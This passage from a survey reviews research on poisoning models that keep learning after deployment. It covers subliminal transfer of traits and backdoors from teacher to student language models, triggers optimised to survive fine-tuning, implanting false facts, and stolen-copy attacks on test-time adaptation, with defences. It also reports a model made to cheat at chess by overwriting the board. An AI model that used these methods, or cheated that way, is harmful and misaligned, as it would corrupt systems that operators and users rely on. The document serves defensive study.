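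The guarantee covers the direction in which the student moves, but not how far it moves. If the unrelated text hardly depends on the weights that hold the trait, the square is close to zero and the student learns almost nothing. Real teachers also take many training steps, which breaks the exact symmetry, although Li and colleagues show that part of the alignment remains.

Hadley and Gultepe tested where the signal comes from in language models. A teacher that loves cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, and a student could pick up such an association even if its weights were quite different. Alternatively, the numbers might depend on accidental quirks of the teacher's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should disrupt meaningful associations, but it made the effect 1.9 times as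 strong in one model and 1.3 times in another. This suggests that accidental quirks carry much of the signal, in which case a student needs to share the teacher's quirks to pick it up.

### How closely must teacher and student match?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) got the same result in *Beyond Owls* when they tried to pass better letter counting from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student whose teacher had no special training in counting.

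The most thorough comparison, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), shows that a match helps greatly but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo used small models whose training histories they knew exactly. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and compared them with control students trained on lists from unbiased models. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control did, and the median gain in probability among those students. Every row except the last is for Pythia, a family of openly released research models.

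| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

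The initial weights in this table are the random numbers that a model has before any training. Sharing them helped Pythia models somewhat, but in a second family, OLMo, it gave no clear advantage by itself. Using exactly the same trained model, which a thief has at least on the day of the theft, helped much more in both families.

The copy may also remain useful as a teacher after the live model has changed. Tang and colleagues used versions of Pythia from different points in its training as teachers and students for one another. Teachers made from the version at 85,000 training steps gave later versions a stronger preference than they gave the 85,000-step version itself. The later versions were better at picking up the signal in these tests.

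With some kinds of data, the teacher and student models don't need to match nearly as closely. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry far more information than text does. Pairs built on the same model then had no consistent advantage. An outsider normally can't supply these probabilities, because users can submit only text. But text about a wide range of subjects may also transfer habits between different models better than lists of numbers do, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). If so, an attacker could sometimes poison a model without a stolen copy.

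The effect is hard to control precisely, even between identical models. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how the student's liking for 30 alternatives changed. In 678 of 900 cases, another alternative gained more than the teacher's favourite. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. This is a problem for an attacker who wants a specific change, though perhaps not for one who wants general damage.

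### Triggers and cheating

A fondness for owls is harmless, and a simple instruction can produce it. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated habits, including a backdoor, could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

Researchers trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, the teacher, to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers kept the half that were most characteristic of it, about 90,000 lists. Student models trained on these lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on 0% of prompts with a man's name or no name. The rate was almost as high, 20.2%, for women's names that had not appeared in the teacher's training. The teachers answered in French on about 95% of prompts with a woman's name, and the rates for individual students ranged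 from 15.0% to 38.8%.

In another experiment, a model played chess against a program so strong that the model could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. Dubiński and colleagues adjusted the internal signals of a larger Qwen model until it cheated nearly every time, then had it produce 100,000 lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists cheated or tried to in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The control students did so in at most 7.3%, so training on number lists doesn't by itself make a model cheat.

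In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than an outsider could submit as text. When the researchers tried the French backdoor with text alone, they needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000. The student didn't answer in French until it had trained on about 3.4 million of them. Its rate of French answers reached 17.0% late in training, then fell to 8.5% by the end.

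Letter counting passed through text much more readily. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters in words, had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests, and removed anything to do with letters or spelling. A student trained on these answers improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%. The student could already count letters to some extent, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may be especially good at strengthening what is already there. That would be worrying if a model already had a weak bad habit, such as occasionally cheating.

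The results also depended heavily on which weights the researchers allowed to change. They trained small add-ons to the network, a common resource-saving method called LoRA. Restricting the add-ons to the attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another, raised the letter-counting score to 59.8%. With the same kind of add-ons throughout the network, students with the French backdoor answered in French at most 1% of the time. An attacker can't choose which weights the operator trains, but one who had a copy and knew the update rule could test in advance whether the attack was likely to work.

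### Would a stolen copy make a good teacher?

These findings suggest that someone who stole a model's weights could train the copy to have a bad habit, have it write innocent-looking text, and get that text into the live model's training data. The live model would then be learning from a teacher that started with almost the same weights. This is an inference that rests on several assumptions, and none of these experiments involved a stolen or deployed model.

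The match between teacher and student is the best supported of them. A recent copy should be close to the live model, and the tests on saved versions of Pythia suggest that some drift is tolerable. But those versions came from the original training of a very small model. A large commercial model that has learned from its users could drift differently.

Text alone can pass on a habit, but the amount needed varies enormously. An attacker with a few accounts could supply eleven thousand ordinary answers, but not millions of number lists, which would also look odd in most services' records. The students in these experiments also trained only on the teacher's text, whereas a deployed model would train on it mixed with everyone else's data. The malicious ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* still worked when mixed with unrelated feedback, but each one openly favored the same answer. It isn't clear that a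 signal spread so thinly over thousands of texts would work as well.

The most doubtful assumption is that the operator would train the live model to imitate the attacker's text. In the kind of live training Cursor used, the model learns from its own responses, so it wouldn't learn to imitate a list of numbers in a user's prompt. The attacker would need an operator that trains the model to imitate outsiders' writing. That could happen if users correct the model's answers and the operator trains on the corrections, or if the operator keeps training the model on text from the web. Grok 4.5 learned from Cursor's data on user interactions, but it isn't clear how much of that data, if any, taught the model to write as its users do.

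An operator that trained on outside text would also be open to simpler attacks. As described earlier, the thief could use the copy to score existing texts by how far each would push the model towards the goal, then submit the highest-scoring ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* mentions a related method, Logit-Linear Selection, which picks out existing examples that agree with a biased teacher. The subliminal approach hides the attack from anyone who reads the data, though other methods can sometimes detect it.

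### Do the habits last?

Hillel and colleagues tested their models immediately after training on the malicious ratings. An adaptive model would keep learning, and later updates might gradually remove the habit, as happened with the poisoned image classifiers.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how well backdoors survive later training. The attacker trains a model to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, but to refuse to answer when the prompt ends with a trigger, a short string of tokens. The attacker then publishes the model. Its new owners, who don't know about the backdoor, train it further, first on clean examples of the same task, then on programming and mathematics with some of the clean examples mixed in to prevent forgetting.

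Simple triggers mostly stopped working, so Cui and colleagues looked for triggers that ordinary training would reinforce. They searched for the one that maximises

(G_b · G_c) / (‖G_b‖ ‖G_c‖)

where G_b is the average training gradient for examples with the trigger and G_c is the average for clean examples. To save computation, they measured both gradients at the output of the network's last layer. The ratio is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This is the logic that an attacker uses to choose poisoned inputs, with honest users doing the work. If the gradients are aligned, each clean training step that improves the model at its proper task also strengthens the backdoor. In one comparison, the ratio was 0.20 for a string of rare tokens and 0.60 for the optimised trigger.

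The table shows how often the trigger worked in two of the three models tested. The middle row in each group shows results for a trigger that the attacker optimised to work well initially, without accounting for later training.

| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean examples | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare tokens | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Optimised for initial success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
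| | Optimised to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | Rare tokens | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | Optimised for initial success | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | Optimised to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Methods that kept the model from forgetting its original task also preserved the backdoor. When the owners of the Qwen model left out the old clean examples while teaching it programming and mathematics, the lasting trigger's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. Including the examples again restored the trigger's success rate to 100% and accuracy to 88%. Freezing part of the network also kept the trigger's success rate at 100%, but the model then learned programming badly.

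Cui and colleagues' attacker fully controls the model's training before its release, which a thief cannot do. The thief can calculate the same gradients on a copy to look for a trigger that should last, but still has to plant it in the live model through inputs. The models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment shows that a backdoor can outlast a good deal of clean training, but it did not test whether an outsider could get one into a live model.

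Repetition can also change what a model treats as fact. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, took Qwen models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and continued their original kind of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. The new text covered 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, in the style of news reports, encyclopedias, forum posts and so on. In a chosen share of the texts, a plausible falsehood replaced the fact. To see which version a model preferred, they calculated

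log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

which is positive when the model finds the true answer more likely. If it gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 and the false one 0.2, the result is about 1.1.

They also had the models answer questions. With falsehoods in 10% of the texts, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half the texts were false, and it passed 55% only when at least 90% were. (The paper's abstract attributes the 55% to a range that begins at half, which its detailed results don't support.)

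These shares are even higher than they seem, because the training data contained only statements about the 52 facts. An attacker who controlled 10% of it would control 10% of everything the model read on the subject. Here the honest texts directly contradicted the false ones, unlike the ordinary ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*. An attacker would have to outnumber a great many truthful sources on a well-known fact, but a few documents might make up most of what the model reads about an obscure one.

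A model often kept preferring the true answer through a long stretch of training and then switched within a short one. When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly a million tokens at the batch size the researchers used. An operator who compared each version with the one before could therefore see little change until the answers flipped. However, scores on a test of common sense fell sharply at every level of poisoning, which was another warning sign.

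Churina and colleagues did not train the poisoned models on true statements afterward, so the experiment doesn't show how long the false beliefs would last. Some of the original knowledge seems to have survived. Copying the internal signals at a suitable layer from a clean model into a poisoned one restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of the cases where it had flipped.

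## How much do the weights add, and what happens as the copy goes out of date?

After the theft, the live model keeps learning from other people while the stolen copy stays the same, so the attacker's calculations tend to become less accurate.

Suppose an attacker copies the one-weight model when its weight is 2, and honest users then send the live model ten inputs of 3 with the right answer, 9. The live weight rises to 2.86. A label of −2.33 would still move the copy's weight to 1.5, as the attacker wants, but it would move the live weight only to 2.21. That is still the right direction, but in a bigger model the direction can also be wrong. With the spam filter, the attacker used an old copy to choose an input that turned out to have no effect.

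How quickly a stolen copy goes out of date depends on the update rule. Tent changes only a small part of the model, so most of the copy keeps matching the deployed model however long it runs. Cursor's live training could change all of Composer's weights every five hours.

### Correcting the copy

An attacker who can see the live model's answers can use them to update the copy. If the model has only one weight, a single answer is enough. The live model turns an input of 3 into 8.59, so its weight must be 2.86, and the attacker can work out that the label now has to be about −14.1. Nobody can solve for a large network's weights this way, but an attacker can train the copy until its answers match the live model's.

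Su, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*. Their attacker knows the model's architecture and its weights at release, and sees the live model's answers to the pictures the attacker submits. The attacker can't see the later weights or other users' pictures.

Even an old copy helps the attacker because, unlike the live model, it doesn't change. Ordinary methods of attacking a model without its weights send it many slightly different versions of a picture and compare the answers. The live model changes with every query, so those answers would come from different models. With the copy, the attacker can adjust each batch of pictures 40 times before sending it to the live model.

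After each poisoned batch, the attacker trains the copy for ten steps to reduce the disagreement

½ [ KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) ], where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the live model's class probabilities for the attacker's own pictures, and q is the copy's. The disagreement is zero when the two match. If the live model is split 70–30 between two classes and the copy 90–10, the disagreement is about 0.135. A service that returned only the winning class would give the attacker much less information.

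Matching the answers doesn't guarantee matching weights, as the earlier two-weight example showed. That is less of a problem here, because the copy began with the right weights and only has to make up for the drift. Su and colleagues' attack also depends more on the answers than on the exact weights, because it never simulates the adaptation step. The attacker looks for pictures that the current model gets wrong, sends them, and relies on the adaptation to reinforce the mistake. An attacker who wanted to forecast several training steps would need a more faithful copy, and this experiment doesn't show that correcting the copy's answers would produce one.

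### Old, corrected and live weights compared

Su and colleagues designed two kinds of poison. For the first, the attacker alters a picture until the model spreads its probability evenly over all the wrong classes and gives none to the right one. Methods like Tent then take a large step to reduce the model's uncertainty, usually towards a wrong answer. The second kind makes the model confident in a particular wrong class, so the picture gets past filters that discard uncertain predictions. The attacker pairs each class with a different wrong class to spread the errors across classes.

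With either kind, the attacker can also require the signals that a poisoned picture produces at each layer to have roughly the same averages and spread as those of the unaltered picture. The idea is that if poison resembles ordinary data inside the network, its harm is more likely to carry over to ordinary users' pictures.

The table shows the percentage of other users' CIFAR-10-C pictures that the model got wrong, averaged over Tent, EATA and SAR. The last two are related to Tent but skip pictures that the model is very unsure about. Without an attack, the model got 18.9% wrong. The attacker supplied half of the data and could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

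| Poison | Copy from release | Corrected copy | Live weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident errors, with the constraint | 27.7% | 42.0% | 45.5% |
| Confident errors, without it | 19.3% | 20.0% | 23.5% |
| Uncertainty, with the constraint | 26.4% | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Uncertainty, without it | 35.4% | 38.1% | 37.8% |

In the top row, using the copy from release caused about a third as many extra errors as using the live weights. Correcting the copy raised that to nearly nine-tenths.

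In the bottom row, the age of the copy hardly mattered. Almost all of the damage was to Tent, whose error rate rose to 63% with the old copy and 72–73% with the others. EATA and SAR filtered out most of the poison whichever weights the attacker used. A picture that the old copy classifies with low confidence will probably get a low-confidence classification from the live model too, so this attack doesn't need an up-to-date copy. Making the live model confidently wrong is harder, because the attacker has to know the current boundaries between classes.

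The constraint also needs current weights, because it matches signals inside the model. Adding the constraint to the uncertainty attack cut the error rate from 35.4% to 26.4% with the old copy, but raised it with the corrected copy.

The results on CIFAR-100-C were less consistent. The constrained attack with confident errors followed the same order as before, with error rates of 45.2%, 54.8% and 57.3%, against 41.4% without an attack. But the unconstrained uncertainty attack did the most damage with the old copy, at 54.5% compared with 48.1% for the live weights. More knowledge can't hurt an attacker who uses it perfectly, but these attacks take shortcuts, which can happen to work better on the wrong model. Tent also did badly on this dataset without any attack. It got 60% of pictures wrong, against 46% for a model that never adapted, and an older attack that Su and colleagues tried for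 comparison lowered its error rate to 42%.

The choice of adaptation method mattered at least as much as the attacker's knowledge. On CIFAR-10-C, the uncertainty attack raised Tent's error rate from 19.7% to 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for a model that never adapts. No attack raised the error rate by more than five percentage points for CoTTA, which keeps a slow-moving average of its weights, or for ROID, which blends its current weights with the original ones. Both methods were less secure on the larger photographs of ImageNet-C, where an attacker who concentrated the poison in a short period raised CoTTA's error rate from 62.5% to 72.4%.

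ROID pulls the live model back towards its release weights by blending the two, and CoTTA resets a few randomly chosen weights to their release values. Both methods limit how far poison can push the model, but they also limit how far it can drift from a thief's copy.

An attacker with half of the data is very powerful. With a tenth of it, the same attacks using a corrected copy still raised Tent's error rate to 39.2%, but raised EATA's to only 22.2% and SAR's to only 19.9%. A smaller share also gives the copy fewer answers to learn from, so it would fall further behind between corrections.

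### When the original weights are enough

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, achieved a precise attack using the weights from release without any correction. Their attacker also doesn't know which adaptation method the operator uses. The attacker wants the model to give a chosen label to any picture with a trigger, such as a patch in each corner or a faint wave pattern, while treating other pictures normally. The trigger has to appear in other people's pictures, for example on a sticker attached to an object they photograph.

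The attacker prepares the poison by practicing on the copy. In each round, the attacker splits their own pictures at random into three groups. One group carries the trigger and stands in for the victims' pictures, another carries the poison, and the third stands in for everyone else's. The attacker runs all three through the copy together and adjusts the poison so that the triggered pictures get the chosen label and the ordinary ones keep their usual answers. After 500 rounds with different splits, the poison works in batches that the attacker has never seen.

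In 99.9% of the rounds, the change that best helped the attack made the model's answers on ordinary pictures less stable. Adding the attack and stability goals together gave a success rate of 38%. Giving priority to the attack, and helping the ordinary pictures only where this barely weakened the attack, raised the rate to 91%.

When each batch had as many poisoned pictures as ordinary ones, the attack succeeded 79–96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without the attack, about 3% of triggered pictures got the chosen label. On ImageNet-C, the attack succeeded 88–97% of the time. The average success rate fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied at random between 10% and 50%, and it fell to about 38% when the share was mostly near 10%. The model's mix of labels stayed close to normal, so an operator watching for a surge in one class would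 have seen little.

The old copy was good enough partly because all five adaptation methods in the test change only the normalisation layers. The attack also acts mainly through the batch averages, which the live model recomputes from each incoming batch. As in Wu and colleagues' attack, the poisoned pictures must be in the same batch as the victim's, so the attacker must keep sending them. A lasting backdoor would have to survive in the weights. Against a model with CoTTA's kind of moving average, the success rate was only 13%, although blurring, cropping and flipping the poisoned pictures brought it back up to 41%.

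### A new copy after every update

Some attackers never fall far behind, because they can take each new version of the model.

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar case in federated learning. Ten devices each adapt a shared model to their own pictures, and a server averages their changes and sends the result to every device. Five of the devices are malicious and poison half of the pictures they adapt to. They receive every new version of the shared model but don't see the other devices' pictures or changes.

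To predict the next version, the attacker assumes that the other devices will go on changing the model much as they have been:

next weights ≈ current weights + η × (others' recent average change + attacker's own change)

Here η controls how strongly the server applies the changes. When the next version arrives, the attacker compares its answers with the prediction and adjusts. The one-weight model shows why this can work. Honest training moves its weight from 2 to 2.18 and then to 2.33. An attacker who had the last two versions and expected another step of the same size would predict 2.48, which is close to the true next value of 2.45.

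Iftee and colleagues compared this attacker with a white-box one who also has the live weights, the gradients and the honest devices' pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, the honest devices classified 81.2% of their pictures correctly without an attack. The constrained uncertainty attack lowered that to 78.0% with predicted weights and 77.4% with full access. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 55.2% with predicted weights and 54.6% with full access.

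The results give little support to the paper's description of the white-box attacks as consistently stronger. Across eight attacks and two datasets, attackers with full access did more harm to the honest devices in 12 of 16 comparisons, but never by more than 0.6 percentage points. In one of the other four, the attacker with less access did nearly two percentage points more harm. For these attacks, at least, a copy one round old is almost as good as the live model.

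### Attackers with no copy at all

An attacker can do some damage without any copy of the weights. *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024) describes an attacker who only sends pictures and reads the answers. The attacker picks a class, sends pictures that belong to it, notes which ones the model gets wrong, and sends those again. Each time, the model adapts to its own mistake and becomes more confident in it. It gradually assigns more of the class's pictures to neighbouring classes, until it stops predicting the attacked class altogether. According to Hoang and colleagues, the operator's only option is then to reset the model to its original weights.

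A simulated classifier that separates two bell curves collapsed only when the adaptation method also trained on randomly altered versions of each input, as most recent methods do. Otherwise, the boundary between the classes moved, but the classifier still predicted both. Hoang and colleagues concede that their goal is weaker than those of white-box attacks. The attacker can make the model stop predicting a class, but can't make it give a chosen label to a chosen picture.

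*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with even less access. This attacker supplies the data for one task in a series, can't see the model or its answers, and knows nothing about the other tasks. They poison the data with ordinary image damage, such as blur, and leave every label correct.

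In one experiment, a model learned CIFAR-10 as five tasks of two classes each, using a method that limits forgetting without storing old pictures. The attacker damaged every picture of only one class in the third task. At the end of training, accuracy was 43.8% on the classes from the first two tasks, compared with 62.3% without the attack, and 50.2% on the classes from the last two tasks, compared with 63.9%.

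Damaging both classes did much less harm. Pawlak and colleagues suspect that when only one class is blurred, the model learns to tell the two apart by the blur rather than by their shapes, and that this also spoils what it has learned about other classes. When they trained a model on all ten classes together, the same poison barely affected the undamaged ones, because training still included clean pictures of them.

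On CIFAR-100, damaging 80% of the pictures in the chosen classes was much less effective than damaging all of them, so the attacker has to control nearly everything the model learns about those classes. Models that rehearse stored examples also resist the attack. But an operator who sets aside part of the new data for testing may not notice it, because the test pictures are damaged in the same way.

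### Should tests assume a fully informed attacker?

Su and colleagues think that earlier experiments overstated the danger, and they object to more than the attacker's access to the weights. On a shared service, an attacker normally can't read other users' pictures, send endless queries without attracting attention, or deliver all the poison before anyone else arrives, but earlier experiments allowed one or more of these. When Su and colleagues removed such privileges, Wu and colleagues' attack raised the average error rate of seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C from 18.3% to only about 20%, and Cong and colleagues' attack raised it to 21.7%.

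The missing weights explain only part of why these attacks did so much worse than before. In the rerun of Wu and colleagues' attack, the attacker also couldn't see the victims' pictures. The poisoned pictures were processed in separate batches, so they couldn't distort the averages that the model applied to anyone else's. When Su and colleagues changed only which weights the attacker used, attacks made with the corrected copy did nearly as much damage as those made with the live model. Their results are a good reason not to give the attacker other people's data, but weaker evidence that hiding the live weights protects anyone, at least when the service returns its probabilities.

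Wang and Chaudhuri assume a fully informed attacker because they consider security by obscurity bad practice and say attackers can often reverse-engineer a model's parameters. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri likewise don't want a defence to pass their tests merely by being secret. They found that even the weaker of their two attackers, who doesn't know what data is coming, could do a lot of harm on difficult classification problems.

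Bose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who watches every training step may seem unrealistic. They assume one because they want to prove a limit on the damage, and a limit that holds for the best-informed attacker also holds for those who know less. They also point out that someone with enough side knowledge can infer hidden parameters from a prediction service, citing work in which Tramèr and colleagues copied models through their public interfaces.

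This last argument applies better to the models in these papers than to large networks. Wang and Chaudhuri, and Bose and colleagues, study averages and linear classifiers. Queries can reveal all the weights of a simple classifier, but Carlini and colleagues used them to recover only the final layer of commercial language models. For a large adaptive model, theft is still much more likely than querying to yield the weights, and a stolen copy has the weights from the day it was taken.

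The disagreement is mostly about the purpose of a test. An operator choosing a defence should ask whether it would survive an attacker who knows everything, because one break-in can end the secrecy and the operator may not find out for months. The white-box papers answer that question. Someone estimating how much harm attackers are likely to do needs to know what they can achieve with an ageing copy, their own inputs and a modest share of the data. Su and colleagues come closer to answering that, though half the data is more than a modest share.

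White-box experiments also don't give an upper bound on the damage, although Iftee and colleagues treat them as one. They would do so only if the attacker used the extra knowledge perfectly. A proof can give a true upper bound, but an experiment measures only what one attack achieved. For example, an operator who tested the unconstrained uncertainty attack on CIFAR-100-C with the live weights would have measured an error rate of 48%, but a thief with the old copy could have caused 55%.

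### Which goals need current weights?

An attacker who wants to do general damage and doesn't mind being noticed gains least from stolen weights. Even without them, the attacker can seriously harm a model that learns from blurred pictures, random noise or resubmitted mistakes. The attack on language models through users' ratings doesn't need the weights either.

The weights help more when the attacker has to be discreet. In *BrainWash*, the weaker noise caused extra forgetting only if the attacker had calculated it on a copy of the model. Inputs that simply made the model uncertain were enough to wreck Tent, but getting past EATA's filters required inputs that made the model confidently wrong, and crafting those depended on up-to-date weights.

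The copy's age matters when the attack relies on a part of the model that keeps changing. The impostors in the face-recognition study relied on a network that never changed, so a stolen copy of it wouldn't go out of date. *BrainWash* relies on the weights from just before a training round, and a thief who stole the model a few rounds earlier doesn't have them.

The most demanding goal is probably the sudden collapse that Pang and colleagues prepared over many updates. Correcting a copy with the live model's answers might not be enough, because a sturdy model and a fragile one can give identical answers, and the attacker couldn't tell from them how far the preparation had got. The attacker would need to see the live weights repeatedly, which takes continuing access to the operator's systems. An intruder with that much access might find it easier to change the weights directly.

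## Which filters and training methods weaken poisoned inputs?

An operator can discard suspicious inputs before the model learns from them, or change the update rule so that accepted inputs have less effect. Both approaches also discard honest data or reduce its effect, even when nobody is attacking. Theft makes both less reliable, because an attacker who has a copy of the model and knows the defence can practise evading it in private.

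### Filters on incoming examples

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri compared three filters for simple classifiers that take one training step per example. The attacker knows the classifier's weights and the filter's exact rule, and sends only examples the filter will accept.

The simplest filter limits an example's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared features. It rejects extreme inputs but ignores whether the label fits. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that such a limit can only slow down an attacker who wants to turn the model into a particular other model. If the limit R is small, the number of poisoned examples that will do the job is roughly proportional to

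(1 / ηR) × log(λ / ε)

where η is the learning rate, λ is the length of the target model's list of weights and ε is how close the attacker wants to get. Halving the limit roughly doubles this number, but it also makes the filter reject more honest examples.

The other two filters need some clean data that the attacker can't touch. The operator uses it to calculate the average example in each class, μ₊ and μ₋. The distance filter accepts an example x with label y only if

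‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two averages, and accepts the example if

|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)| ≤ τ

The screening rule in the earlier spam-filter example amounted to a slab filter with a length limit. Suppose spam averages (0.7, 0) and legitimate mail averages (−0.7, 0). With τ at 0.42, the slab filter accepts a message labelled as spam only if its first feature is between 0.4 and 1. Any accepted message that changes the weights raises w₁, so an attacker cannot reverse the meaning of the first feature. But the slab filter ignores the second feature, and three poisoned inputs used this gap to get a spam message through.

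A distance filter with τ at 0.3 would have rejected those three inputs, along with any honest message that was unusual but harmless. With τ at 0.8, it would accept a message with features (−0.1, 0) and a false spam label, and each copy would lower w₁ by 0.01. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that the attacker can succeed quickly once τ is larger than the distance from zero to the nearer class average, which is 0.7 here.

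The filter tests used measurements of tumours, handwritten digits, pictures of bags and sandals, and film reviews. In one set of tests, the attacker added 80 to 200 poisoned examples at the end of the stream to reverse the classifier. The slab filter could prevent this even when it was loose enough to accept 70–80% of honest examples. The length limit was the weakest of the three filters.

In the other tests, the attacker poisoned a tenth of the stream without knowing what data was coming. The slab filter did best on all four datasets. The distance filter beat the length limit on three, but not on film reviews, where an attacker facing a weak filter caused more errors than they sent poisoned examples. The best thresholds mostly let through 70% or 90% of honest examples. Stricter ones discarded so much honest data that the classifier learned slowly.

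Two artificial cases show why some tasks are harder to defend. In the first, the input is always 1 or −1 and the label is its sign, so every honest example teaches the whole task. An attacker with one poisoned example for every ten honest ones can't make the model misclassify more than 10% of the honest examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each honest example contains only one of them. A poisoned example can push all 10,000 weights slightly the wrong way, while an honest one corrects a single weight, so the same attacker can cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples.

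The attacker in these tests already has the model's weights, so stealing them would not help. A bigger doubt is whether the slab filter would work as well against other goals. The attacker here tries to reverse the classifier, which means moving it in the direction that the slab filter restricts. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri left targeted errors, backdoors and neural networks to later work.

Another common filter, which the comparison didn't include, rejects examples with a high loss. In the one-weight model with a weight of 2, an input of 3 with the false label 0 has a loss of 36, so a limit of 20 would exclude it. A false label of 2 has a loss of 16, so it passes the filter and lowers the weight to 1.76. The limit also blocks useful data. If conditions change and the correct label for the same input becomes 12, the loss is again 36, and the model never learns from that example. Since the loss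 depends on the current weights, a thief with a recent copy can calculate how false a label can be and still pass the filter.

### Smaller steps and clipped gradients

Lowering the learning rate reduces the effect of every input, honest or poisoned, by the same factor. At a rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the false label 0 lowers the one-weight model's weight from 2 to 1.964 instead of 1.64. The smaller steps give the operator more time to notice an attack, but they don't reduce its eventual effect. If one label in ten is 0 and the rest are 9, the weight settles around 2.7 at either rate, compared with 3 on clean data.

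Clipping limits only large gradients. It replaces a gradient g with

g × min(1, c / ‖g‖)

so that no gradient is longer than c. It matters whether the operator clips each example's gradient or only the average for a batch. Suppose that 19 honest examples each have a gradient of −18, and the attacker adds one with the absurd label −100, which has a gradient of 636. The average is 14.7. A limit of 20 on the average does nothing, and the weight falls although 19 of the 20 examples called for a rise. If the operator clips each gradient to 20 first, the average is −16.1 and the weight rises.

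A thief who knows the clipping limit can keep each input's gradient just below it and send more poisoned inputs. Clipping therefore makes the attack depend more on the attacker's share of the data and less on any single input. It also slows learning from rare but important honest examples, which may have large gradients.

### Medians in place of means

Wu and colleagues' attack on test-time adaptation distorts the batch averages in a model's normalisation layers. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean in those layers with the median, the middle value. An attacker can move a mean any distance with one extreme value, but the median stays within the range of the clean values as long as the attacker supplies less than half of all the values.

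In the earlier example, the attacker's picture turned a clean signal of 0.5 into −0.11. With the median, the signal becomes about 0.1, so it keeps its sign. It is still much too small, because MedBN calculates the spread as the average squared distance from the median, and the attacker's picture inflates that average. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but made the model substantially less accurate.

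The table shows how often the attacker got a victim's picture misclassified as a chosen label.

| Pictures | Attacker's share of the batch | Adaptation method | With means | With medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | Recomputed averages only | 83.9% | 19.2% |
| | | Tent | 72.4% | 18.4% |
| | | SoTTA | 21.5% | 7.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | Recomputed averages only | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| | | Tent | 91.5% | 0.4% |
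| | | SoTTA | 15.3% | 0.8% |

SoTTA already had some protection because it blends each batch's averages with earlier ones. For a model that only recomputes its averages, switching to medians slightly raised the error rate without an attack, from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. Medians gave less protection as the attacker's share of each batch grew. When the attacker controlled 40% of each CIFAR-10-C batch, the attack succeeded 38% of the time against medians and 99% against averages.

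These attackers knew the live weights, the other pictures in the batch and the defence. Park and colleagues also tested an attacker who had only the weights from release, as a thief with an old copy would. Against Tent, this attacker succeeded 53.7% of the time when the model used means and 11.2% when it used medians, so the defence doesn't depend on keeping the weights secret. Another attacker tried to evade the defence by keeping the median of the poisoned signals close to that of the clean ones, but succeeded only 7.5% of the time. The ordinary attack succeeded more often, so this result is weak evidence of what a better-designed attack could do.

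Using medians instead of means protects the normalisation layers but does not change the gradient step. When the attacker aimed for general damage and poisoned every batch of CIFAR-10-C, Tent got 25.8% of clean pictures wrong with medians and 35.7% with means. For a single poisoned batch, the error rates were 20.3% with medians and 28.1% with means.

### Four ways to steady test-time adaptation

Su and colleagues tested four other defences on a model that adapts in the same way as Tent. The attacker again supplied half of the data and used a corrected copy.

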